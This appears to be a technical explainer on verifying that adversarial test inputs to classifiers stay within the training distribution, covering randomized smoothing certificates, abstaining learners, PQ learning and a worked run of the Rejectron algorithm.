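# Checking whether adversarial test inputs stay within the data distribution

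## The question and the terms needed to state it

A classifier is a program that gives each input a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Developers train most classifiers on labelled examples and then use them on new inputs, assuming that these come from the same source. An attacker can deliberately break that assumption. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call an input adversarial if an attacker designed it to make the model err, whatever the input looks like. Much of the research on defences has used a narrower definition, in which the attacker is given an ordinary input and may move it only a short distance. The defender then tries to ensure that no input within that distance, a set called the norm ball, fools the model.

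Many harmful inputs fall outside any such ball. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes spammers who get explicit images past a filter by laying a large coloured rectangle over them, and a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 that may miss the abnormalities of COVID-19 even though no one is attacking it. The defender can instead drop the distance limit and examine the inputs. The defender has a sample of honest data and test inputs that might not be honest. Can the defender check that the test inputs still look like honest data, or at least that any difference doesn't harm the predictions?

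### Distributions, rules and distances

The honest distribution, P, is the distribution that the training data and all untampered test inputs come from. The learner has a finite sample from P but doesn't know P itself. The attacker's source, Q, is whatever process produces the attacked test inputs. Q may be a fixed distribution, such as photographs taken at night when P consists of photographs taken by day. But it doesn't have to be, since an attacker can study the finished model and design test inputs one by one to exploit its weaknesses. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, distinguishes two ways an attacker can break the standard assumption. The attacker can change the distribution that each input comes from, or can make the inputs depend on one another, for instance by sending the same one repeatedly.

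A sample alone doesn't determine the labels of inputs outside it, so learning theory also assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to a known hypothesis class. For example, if the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the class could be the set of threshold rules. The rule with threshold a gives label 1 to every input at or above a, and label 0 to the rest. The learner knows that some value of a is correct, but not which one. Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the rule stays the same between training and test. They think this is reasonable for detecting illegal images, because United States law defines them by their content alone, though the assumption fails if the law changes between training and test.

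The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a hypothesis class is. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way, and d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the left of two points and 0 to the right one, so thresholds have d = 1 (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*). Intervals, which give label 1 to everything between two end points, shatter two points but not three, because no interval can contain the outer two and miss the middle one. In ordinary learning with n labelled samples from P, the error on fresh honest inputs falls roughly as d/n.

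The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and a bent one with probability 0.7, the distance between them is 0.2, because no event's probability differs by more. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Goldwasser and colleagues use an equivalent interpretation in their proofs, in which one produces a draw from Q by drawing from P and changing the result with a probability equal to the distance.

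### The check as a verification problem

A verifier receives a sample from P and a batch, which is a set of test inputs to judge together. It then accepts or rejects the batch. In some versions it can also abstain, which means declining to predict on particular inputs while answering the others. Completeness guarantees that the verifier seldom rejects honest inputs. Soundness guarantees that whatever it accepts meets the stated condition, such as a low error rate. Either guarantee is trivial to meet alone, since a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

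Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the pair an exact form. Their learner sees labelled samples from P and unlabelled samples from Q, and either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. For a chosen error level ε and failure probability δ, two things must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier disagrees with the true rule on at most a share ε of Q.
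- Completeness: if Q equals P, the learner accepts.

Soundness here concerns errors and does not require Q to be close to P. If Q differs from P without hurting the classifier, the two conditions allow the learner to either accept or reject it. A learner could therefore reject at the slightest harmless drift, which would be a nuisance in practice. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) partly addresses this with a stronger completeness condition, which requires the learner to accept whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most a set value θ.

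### What "in distribution" can mean

Someone who asks whether test inputs are "in distribution" may have any of three claims in mind.

- The support claim: this input could have come from P. It holds when the input lies in the support of P, which is roughly the set of inputs that P can produce.
- The source claim: this batch was drawn from P.
- The error claim: the model makes few errors on this batch.

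The source claim nearly implies the other two. If P produced the batch, every input in it is a possible honest input, and in a large batch the error rate will lie close to the model's error rate on P. The reverse inferences fail. Suppose, in the threshold example, that P produces only inputs between 0.6 and 0.9 and that all the training inputs carry label 1. An input at 0.95 cannot have come from P, yet its label is certain, since any threshold that gives 1 to the training inputs gives 1 to everything above them. Here the support claim is false and the prediction is right. If a batch instead repeats one easy honest input a thousand times, the model gets the whole batch right, but P almost certainly did not produce that batch.

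A defender who cares only about predictions can settle for the error claim. This also avoids testing directly whether Q is close to P, which, as Klivans and colleagues point out, takes a number of samples exponential in the dimension of the data, even in simple cases. But the error claim is hard to verify because the test inputs arrive without labels. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, captures this difficulty with a quantity λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in the hypothesis class can reach. λ is 0 if one rule fits both sets of labels perfectly, and large if the labels have changed so that no rule fits both well. In general, nobody can estimate λ without test labels, so a verifier can vouch for a low error rate only by assuming that a common rule still governs the labels.

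### An attacker who sends only errors

Suppose a model errs on 1% of honest inputs, which are drawn from P. An attacker also draws inputs from P, checks how the model labels each one, and sends only those it gets wrong, without altering them.

Let E be the set of inputs on which the model errs, so that P(E) = 0.01. The attacker's source is P cut down to E and scaled up to a total of 1. For any event A,

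Q(A) = P(A ∩ E) / P(E) = 100 · P(A ∩ E).

Every input the attacker sends lies in the support of P, so the support claim holds for each one. The error rate is 100%, so the error claim fails. The total variation distance between P and Q is 0.99. The event E gives this value, since Q(E) − P(E) = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and no other event gives a larger one, because Q(A) − P(A) is at most 99 · P(A ∩ E), which is at most 0.99. Q can therefore lie entirely inside the support of P and still be close to the maximum distance of 1 from P, and staying in the support does not limit the error rate.

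The security literature describes simpler relatives of this attacker. In the "test set attack" described by Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow considers an attacker who then repeats the first error found. Against a classifier with a 2% error rate, this attacker needs 50 tries on average to find an error, and the total error rate over 10,000 inputs is 99.51%. A norm-ball certificate does not stop this attack, because the inputs are not perturbed. A defender can stop it by refusing any input seen before, but Goodfellow acknowledges that this defense fails once the attacker has collected enough different errors in advance. The errors-only attacker collects errors in this way, and needs an average of 100 honest draws per error, or about a million for a batch of 10,000, as well as some means of knowing the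 true labels.

A verifier who never rejects a possible honest input must accept any single input from this attacker. One who is willing to reject a few honest inputs can stop a limited share of the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if Q gives no input more than Λ times the probability that P gives it, then a rule that rejects a share r of P rejects at most a share Λr of Q. For the errors-only attacker Λ is 100, so a rule that rejects 0.1% of honest inputs stops at most 10% of the attack. Stopping all of it means rejecting at least 1% of honest inputs, namely the whole of E. A defender who knew E could correct the model instead, but still couldn't reliably tell whether a single input came from the attacker. If one input in 10,000 comes from the attacker, about 99 of every 100 inputs that land in E are honest.

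General results on single inputs are also discouraging. Goel and colleagues call detecting outliers from one sample "nearly impossible". Perfect detection is impossible when the supports of the two distributions overlap, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it can fail even when they don't, if the detector has seen only honest data and nothing else restricts the distributions. Many detectors reduce each input to a single score of how typical it looks. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a 2021 theorem of Zhang and colleagues that, unless the score almost determines the input, some Q other than P produces exactly the same distribution of scores. The detector then flags inputs from that Q no more often than it flags inputs from P.

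A batch can provide much stronger evidence than a single input. P produces m errors in a row with probability 0.01 to the power m, which is one in 10,000 for two inputs and one in ten billion for five. Five true labels would therefore be almost conclusive evidence against the errors-only attacker. Without labels, the defender has to find something else that the errors share. Suppose the model classifies handwritten digits and its errors are the sevens with a crossbar. An honest batch of 200 then contains about two crossed sevens and the attacker's contains 200, so counting them reveals the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same observation about a cluster of new lung scans that each look normal but are suspicious as a group. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) treats the whole problem as deciding whether a set of new inputs is collectively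 anomalous, with a set of one as the hardest case. An attacker's batch may still pass if it is small or if its errors have no common feature that the defender thinks to measure.

### Why the learner must be able to abstain

The errors-only attacker exploits the learner's mistakes on inputs that P can produce, while an attacker who leaves the support of P can exploit the learner's lack of data there. In the threshold example, suppose every training input lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and has label 1. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.5 both fit these data perfectly, but they give different labels to an input at 0.3. More honest data will not show which label is right, because P produces no inputs there. Whichever label the learner chooses will be wrong if the other threshold is the true one. Goel and colleagues use the term "disagreement region" for the inputs on which the rules that fit the training data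 disagree, and an attacker can place a whole batch inside it. In the extreme case that Goldwasser and colleagues consider, P puts all its weight on a single point, and no learner that must label every input can guarantee few errors on arbitrary test inputs.

A learner that may abstain can make such a promise, and the completeness condition keeps it from abstaining too often on honest inputs. A fixed limit on abstention on Q makes no sense, because an attacker may send only inputs on which the learner should abstain. For this reason, Goel and colleagues count an abstention as a mistake only when the input was honest. Goldwasser and colleagues show instead that the abstention rate on Q is at most the abstention rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. For the errors-only attacker and a learner that abstains exactly on E, this bound is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and the learner does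 abstain on everything the attacker sends.

### Four views of the check

One view is that the defender should certify each input against a fixed set of changes, such as those within a norm ball, whatever the input's source. Another is that the defender should compare test inputs with training data and abstain where they differ too much. PQ learning does this using labelled samples from the training distribution P and unlabelled samples from the test distribution Q. A third view is that the supplier of the inputs should have to prove where they came from. The proof would need the kind of soundness that *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) defines for learning with an untrusted helper, which must hold even if the prover is malicious and has unlimited computing power. A fourth view is that defenders with limited resources cannot detect certain attacks. These include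 the transferable attacks that Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss describe in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, which fool every defender of a given size using inputs that such defenders flag about as often as honest ones.

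## First view: certify each input against a fixed set of changes

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input in a fixed set around a given one. The set is usually a norm ball. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that researchers turned to certificates after stronger attacks broke most of the defences they had tested only against known attacks. A certificate covers every change inside the set, including changes that no attacker has tried.

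Suppose the defender can certify that the classifier gives the same label to every input within distance R of an input z. If an attacker made z by moving an honest input x by less than R, then x also gets that label, so the attack has not changed the prediction. The defender needs only z to establish this, without a batch of inputs or any assumption about the attacker's source Q. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model and designs each input in response to earlier answers. Detecting outliers one at a time is nearly impossible, but the defender doesn't need to know whether anyone tampered with z.

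The guarantee depends on the size of the change, and it does not help against the errors-only attacker, who changes nothing.

### Randomized smoothing

Some certification methods analyze a network's architecture and weights, which typically limits them to smaller models. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. Given an input x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give when random noise is added to x. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each coordinate, such as each pixel value of an image.

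Let p₁ be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same label to every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it:

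1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the guessed label appears.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p₁ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 minus this bound as an upper bound on p₂.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the label with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁), using the bound for p₁. Otherwise abstain.

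Suppose σ = 0.5 and the guessed label appears 90,300 times. The lower bound on p₁ is then about 0.90, and R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker staying within R could change 100 pixel values by about 16 of their 255 levels each.

Moving x by a distance t moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by t, and the proof depends on how much the old and new clouds overlap. They largely coincide if t is small compared with σ. The worst possible f for the defender has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. For this f, the probability of the top label falls from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − t/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the example, it falls from 0.90 to about 0.68 at t = 0.4 and to 0.50 at t = 0.64, where another label can take over. Because f could have this boundary, these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger ball.

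The certificate holds for g, not for the original classifier f, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the radii as typically conservative. Sampling also limits the radii, since the formula gives only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. A larger σ raises that ceiling but blurs the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions for 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and for 12% at radius 3. The model used at radius 0.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and the one used at radius 3 had 44%. Later methods do better, but they still certify fewer images as the radius grows. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists earlier smoothing methods that certify 67% to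 81% of test images at radius 0.25 and 34% to 39% at radius 1. Its own method certifies more at each radius.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still describes the many runs needed per input as the drawback of certificates that treat the model as a black box. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes a faster variant, but notes that certified radii are inherently small when distance is measured as the largest change to any single pixel value.

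### Constant predictions and correct predictions

A smoothing certificate guarantees that the prediction stays constant in the ball. A defender might instead want it to stay correct there, and the two requirements can conflict. Suppose the true threshold in the earlier example of threshold rules is 0.5. An honest input at 0.52 has label 1, and a ball of radius 0.05 around it runs from 0.47 to 0.57. A classifier with threshold 0.45 passes the constancy check because it gives label 1 to the whole ball, but it mislabels everything from 0.47 up to 0.5. The true rule is correct throughout the ball but fails the check because its label changes at 0.5.

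Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) acknowledge in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* that, under the commonly used definition, even the true labelling can count as non-robust. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls the two requirements "constant-in-the-ball" and "exact-in-the-ball" and gives a more extreme case. The inputs are strings of bits, with label 1 if the number of ones is odd. Flipping any bit changes the true label, so the true rule fails constancy on every input. If all strings are equally likely, a classifier that always answers 0 fails on only half of them, so training for constancy would favour this useless classifier over the true rule.

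In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) set out two assumptions under which the requirements coincide: the classifier is right on the original input, and no change within the ball alters the true label. Gourdeau considers the second assumption reasonable for photographs of boats and dogs, but doubtful for handwritten digits, where a short stroke can turn a 3 into an 8.

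Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on images of digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used a model certified on 87% of test images against changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered images so that people would read a different digit. People changed their label for 88% of the images altered by hand, and the model's label matched the human label on only 12% of them. It matched on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed that the model would keep the old label after the digit had changed. A smaller limit would avoid this failure, but they found that even models robust to changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to such images than undefended models.

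Requiring correctness in the ball is difficult because honest data may not determine the right labels there. In an example from Gourdeau, the first two bits of every honest input are equal. The rules "the label is the first bit" and "the label is the second bit" then give the same label on all honest data, but different labels once an attacker flips one of those bits. Gourdeau proves that no non-trivial hypothesis class on bit strings is robustly learnable in this sense for every P, even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

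Some limits apply even when P is known. Diochnos and colleagues study a classifier that errs on 1% of honest inputs, where those inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. From at least half of the inputs, an attacker can reach an error by flipping about 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits out of 10,000. Dai and Gifford (2021) prove a related limit on constancy in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*. For any classifier of n-by-n images, and for every class but one, a change of Euclidean size proportional to √n can alter the label of all but a tiny fraction of the images in the class. This change is relatively small for large images, because the distance between two unrelated images grows in proportion to n. But the theorem covers all possible grids of pixels, most of which look like static, and natural photographs could fall in the exempt fraction. Diochnos and colleagues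 likewise say their bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

### A guarantee of the right label

A classifier that gives every input the same label passes every constancy check, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*. Their robustly-reliable learner gives a stronger guarantee. For a test input z, it returns a label and a reliability radius η. The label is correct if the true rule is in the hypothesis class and the attacker moved the input by less than η. The learner abstains when it can guarantee nothing.

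The learner considers every rule in the class that fits the training data perfectly. The true rule is one of them, so wherever they all agree, their label must be right. No learner can guarantee a label where the rules disagree, so no learner with the same kind of guarantee can give a larger radius at any input.

Suppose the largest training input with label 0 is 0.4 and the smallest with label 1 is 0.6. The true threshold then lies between them, so every input up to 0.4 certainly has label 0 and every input from 0.6 upwards certainly has label 1. For a test input at 0.75, the guarantee depends on which label the defender wants:

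- If the defender wants the label of the honest input before the attack, the reliability radius is 0.15. An attacker who moved the input by less than that must have started above 0.6, where the label is also 1.
- If the defender wants the true label of the input as it now stands, the radius is infinite. An input at 0.75 has label 1 wherever it came from.

For an input at 0.5, the learner abstains in both cases. Balcan and colleagues also consider an attacker with a motive, such as a loan applicant who alters an application only if the honest version would be refused. If every remaining rule would refuse the application as submitted, the honest version deserved refusal too, however much the applicant changed.

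This learner also withstands the errors-only attacker. If the model is one of the rules that fit the training data, all its errors lie where those rules disagree, so the learner abstains on everything the attacker sends.

How often the learner abstains on other inputs depends on the class of rules and the data. Balcan and colleagues analyse linear rules for honest data with a centred bell-shaped distribution, such as a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. If the attacker can move inputs by at most 0.05, then at least 90% of honest inputs, less a term that shrinks as the training sample grows, keep a guaranteed label for the input as it stands. To compute the radius for a linear rule, the learner solves an optimization problem to find the nearest point where two rules that fit the training data perfectly disagree. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently for neural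 networks, the models for which smoothing was designed. If no rule fits the data perfectly, the learner can keep all rules with a training error up to some limit, but the guarantee then holds only if the true rule is among them.

### Replacing the ball

The noise used in smoothing determines the shape of the certified region, so round Gaussian noise gives a ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with other distributions, which can certify regions that stretch further in some directions than in others. These regions are still sets of small numerical changes, while fog or a new light source is hard to describe with a formula.

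In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn the perturbation set from examples. They collect pairs of images, one an altered version of the other, and train a generative model on them. The model learns to encode each alteration as a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and to recreate the altered image from the original and this vector. The perturbation set of an image x is everything the model generates from x with latent vectors up to a chosen length. Smoothing the classifier with noise in the latent space then certifies that its prediction is the same for every image generated within a latent radius.

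Wong and Kolter trained such a model on twelve kinds of severe corruption of CIFAR-10 images, including blur, snow and heavy compression. Half of the corruptions had latent vectors of length 3.9 or less. At that radius, the classifier trained with the most noise had a certified accuracy of 39%. At radius 10.2, which covers three quarters of the corruptions, none of their classifiers certified any image. The 3.9 radius largely covers defocus blur and compression, while fog, frost and snow need latent vectors longer than 5. The certificate applies only to images that the model generates. A real foggy photograph may differ slightly from the closest generated one, and the certificate does not rule out a label change between the two.

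*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) instead bounds the probability that a random perturbation makes a language model fail, even if the distribution of perturbations is unknown. This probability is at most a fixed multiple of the failure probability under simple reference noise, such as uniform noise in a box, plus a small remainder. The multiple must be about a million if, for example, the true perturbations fill only half the box's width in each of 20 coordinates. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who picks the worst perturbation rather than drawing one at random.

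### Certificates for a whole distribution

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) certify a model's average accuracy on every distribution near P. They measure nearness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The attacker may move some inputs farther than others. Moving a tenth of the inputs by 1 and leaving the rest alone gives an average distance of 0.1, the same as moving every input by 0.1. Kumar and colleagues assume that moved inputs keep their labels.

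Their model adds noise to each input once and labels the result. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the distance between P and Q is at most ε, the accuracies on P and Q differ by at most

erf(ε / (2√2 · σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. For σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 costs at most 8 percentage points of accuracy and a shift of 0.5 at most 38. By the same formula, a source that takes accuracy from 99% to 0 must lie at least 5.2σ from P. The errors-only attacker's source is therefore far from P by this measure too.

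Kumar and colleagues also measure distance by shifts in colour balance, hue, brightness and saturation, which can look mild to a person yet change every pixel value a lot. With one kind of smoothing, which keeps a randomly chosen colour channel, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 87.1% however large the colour shift. A certificate for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds to compute. Earlier Wasserstein bounds required a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and that limit is extremely large for deep networks.

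A Wasserstein certificate guarantees nothing about any single prediction. The defender must also fix the distance measure in advance, and Kumar and colleagues accept that theirs may not suit changes such as weather or facial expressions. The certificate does not establish that the shift is at most ε, so the defender would need to compare a batch of test inputs with honest data to check this.

Balcan and colleagues instead certify individual predictions under distribution shift. Their learner answers only when all rules that perfectly fit the training data agree on the label. If the same true rule governs P and Q, that label is correct for any Q, even one that shares no inputs with P. Q affects only how often the learner can answer. To measure this effect, they take the rules that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of P and find the probability under Q of an input on which some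 of these rules disagree. The disagreement coefficient Θ is the largest ratio of this probability to r, over all r above an error level ε. With enough training data, the learner answers on at least a share 1 − Θε − δ of Q on average, where δ is a small failure probability.

For example, let P be uniform between 0 and 1 with a true threshold of 0.5. Rules within r of the true rule have thresholds between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r. If Q is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, an input from Q falls in this range with probability 10r, so Θ = 10. For ε = 0.005, the learner answers on at least 95% of Q, minus δ. An attacker who sends only inputs very close to 0.5 can make the learner abstain on all of them, but cannot make it guarantee a wrong label.

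### Unnatural inputs inside the ball and natural ones outside

Critics of norm balls object that they contain the wrong inputs. Most points in a ball around a photograph are the photograph plus faint speckle, which no camera would produce. Smoothing adds noise much larger than the changes it certifies. Cohen and colleagues note that, with moderately high noise in high dimensions, noisy images and natural images have virtually no overlap, so they train the base classifier on noisy images. Many realistic changes also lie outside the ball. A coloured rectangle of 100 by 100 pixels, like those the spammers used, moves an image by about 87 if it changes each colour value by half its range, while the radii that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet go up to 3. Distance is also a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph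 with a pineapple, which moved the image by 19, and produced random noise of exactly the same size for comparison.

Defenders of fixed sets can reply that anyone can check whether an input lies within a stated distance of another, but no procedure decides whether an image is natural. A result of Tramèr and colleagues supports them. If a distance always placed inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels, giving each new input the label of its nearest labelled example would solve the classification task perfectly. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as the task itself, so anyone who waits for the ideal set before certifying inputs will never certify any.

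Even a simple set of changes can be hard to check. Ashtiani and colleagues show that for some simple hypothesis classes, no finite number of queries to a model is enough to certify its robustness. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the model with one whose sensitivity to small changes has a known limit.

The reply justifies proving theorems about fixed sets, but the defender still cannot check whether a real attacker stayed inside one, because that requires comparing z with x, and the defender sees only z. A learned perturbation set has the same problem, and it also depends on how well the generative model matches real changes. Balcan and colleagues' guarantee for the input as received assumes no limit on the attacker's changes. It instead assumes that the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class, and it requires the learner to abstain wherever the training data do not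 determine the label.

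## Second view: compare test inputs with training data and abstain

The robustly-reliable learner abstains wherever two rules that fit the training data disagree. It makes no mistakes if the true rule is in the hypothesis class, but it can abstain on almost everything. Suppose each rule assigns label 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it, and all 1,000 training inputs have label 0. The true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs, so the learner abstains on every input in those gaps.

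A learner that sees the test inputs before it answers can do much better. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest abstaining in every gap that holds more than k test inputs and answering 0 everywhere else. The true interval contains no training input, so it fits inside a single gap, and the learner makes at most k errors. With 1,000 test inputs and k = 20, the error rate is at most 2%. The rule rarely affects honest users, because when training and test inputs come from the same source, fewer than one batch in 2,000 contains a run of more than 20 test inputs with no training input among them. If an attacker sends one input 1,000 times, all the copies land in the same gap, and the learner abstains on the whole batch.

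The learner in this example uses unlabelled test inputs and can abstain. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) identifies these two abilities as the way around the known result that learning is impossible when P and Q may differ arbitrarily. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to systems that learn by imitating an expert's actions.

### PQ learning

PQ learning takes its name from the two distributions. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a selected set S. It answers h(x) if x lies in S, and abstains otherwise. Two rates measure its performance, here in the notation of Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*:

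- rej_P is the probability that a fresh input from P lies outside S.
- err_Q is the probability that a fresh input from Q lies in S and h gives it the wrong label.

The error rate err_Q is the fraction of all inputs from Q that the learner answers incorrectly, and the total includes inputs on which it abstains. A learner that answers a tenth of the inputs from Q and gets half of those wrong has err_Q = 0.05. A PQ learner must keep rej_P + err_Q at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class.

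The definition sets no limit on abstention on Q. The earlier bound on it, rej_P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, is often pessimistic. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies edible mushrooms. It is trained on 100 equally common species and tested on ten, one of which is new. The distance between the two distributions is 0.91, but the classifier needs to abstain only on the new species, which makes up a tenth of the test inputs.

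In this version Q is a fixed distribution, but Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse an attacker who chooses test inputs individually. The learner first fits h, and n honest test inputs arrive. The attacker, who knows the training data, the true rule, h and the learner's code, may replace any number of these inputs with anything. The learner then chooses S. The error rate becomes the share of the altered batch that h answers wrongly, and the rejection rate becomes the share of the original honest inputs that fall outside S. The attacker may also add correctly labelled inputs to the training set.

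### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for regions where the training data leave the label open and many test inputs fall:

1. Fit a classifier h with as few training errors as possible. Let S contain every input.
2. Search the hypothesis class for the rule c with the highest score. The score is the share of test inputs that lie in S and on which c and h disagree, minus n + 1 times the share of training inputs on which they disagree.
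3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop and return h and S.
4. Otherwise remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

One disagreement with h on the training data lowers a rule's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than disagreements on all the test inputs together can add. The rule with the highest score therefore matches h on every training input. An ordinary learning algorithm can find this rule. The defender gives it an artificial data set that contains each training input n + 1 times with h's label, and each test input still in S once with the opposite of h's label. The rule with the fewest errors on this data set has the highest score. Every round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

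A simpler method is to train a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and abstain on whatever it flags. If the rules are linear, however, a linear classifier of this kind can miss a dense cluster of test inputs close to non-adversarial ones. Two linear rules that agree on all the training data may still disagree on that cluster.

### A run by hand

Suppose a learner fits a threshold rule to ten training inputs. The inputs at 0.05, 0.12, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.40 have label 0, and those at 0.60, 0.68, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.93 have label 1. The true threshold is 0.45, but the learner outputs 0.50, which fits the data equally well. An attacker who knows both thresholds puts four inputs between them. Let ε = 0.2.

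| Test input | Value | Label from h | True label | Learner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0 | 1 | abstains |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 | abstains |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 | abstains |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0 | 1 | abstains |
| 7 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, a threshold of 0.41 disagrees with h on inputs 3 to 6 and on no training input, so it scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.60 disagrees on inputs 7 and 8 and scores 0.2. A threshold of 0.35 would add input 2 to the disagreements on inputs 3 to 6, but it also disagrees with h on the training input at 0.40, which subtracts 1.1 and brings the score to −0.6. The threshold of 0.41 has the highest score, so the learner stops answering from 0.41 up to 0.50.

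In round 2, the best remaining rule is the threshold 0.60, which still has a score of 0.2. This does not exceed ε, so the algorithm stops.

Without abstention, h would have made four errors, and now the learner makes none. But if the true threshold were 0.60, its answers on inputs 7 and 8 would both be wrong, an error rate of exactly ε. With ε = 0.1, the learner would run another round and abstain on those two as well.

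### Why errors and abstentions stay low

The limit on errors in the batch holds with certainty. The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2, and it matches h on every training input. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would score more than ε and the algorithm could not stop.

This defeats the errors-only attacker, provided the true rule is in the class. When every input in the batch is an error of h, the learner must abstain on at least a fraction 1 − ε of them. It doesn't need labels for the batch or a guess in advance about what the errors have in common.

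The limit on abstention relies on a symmetry between training inputs and honest test inputs. Both come from P, so one can imagine drawing 2n inputs together and splitting them at random into two halves. Rejectron never abstains on a training input. If a fixed S leaves out k of the 2n inputs, the probability that all k land in the test half is at most 2 to the power −k. The algorithm has many possible sets to choose from, but h and fewer than 1/ε other rules determine each of them, and a class with VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most (2n)^d ways. Counting the sets and adding up the probabilities gives a limit on the share of honest test inputs outside S. With probability at least 1 − δ it is at most

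(1/n) · ((2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)).

This holds whatever the attacker sends. Since ε appears in the denominator, a defender who wants fewer errors must put up with more abstention.

### How much data the guarantee needs

To balance the two rates for fresh inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues set ε to

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, err_Q is at most 2ε* and rej_P is at most ε*. For thresholds (d = 1), with δ = 0.01 and 10,000 inputs from each source, ε* is 0.095, so the learner errs on at most 19% of Q and abstains on at most 9.5% of P. With a million inputs from each source, these limits drop to 2.2% and 1.1%. For the attacked batch itself, the constants are smaller, and both rates are at most 5.4% with 10,000 inputs.

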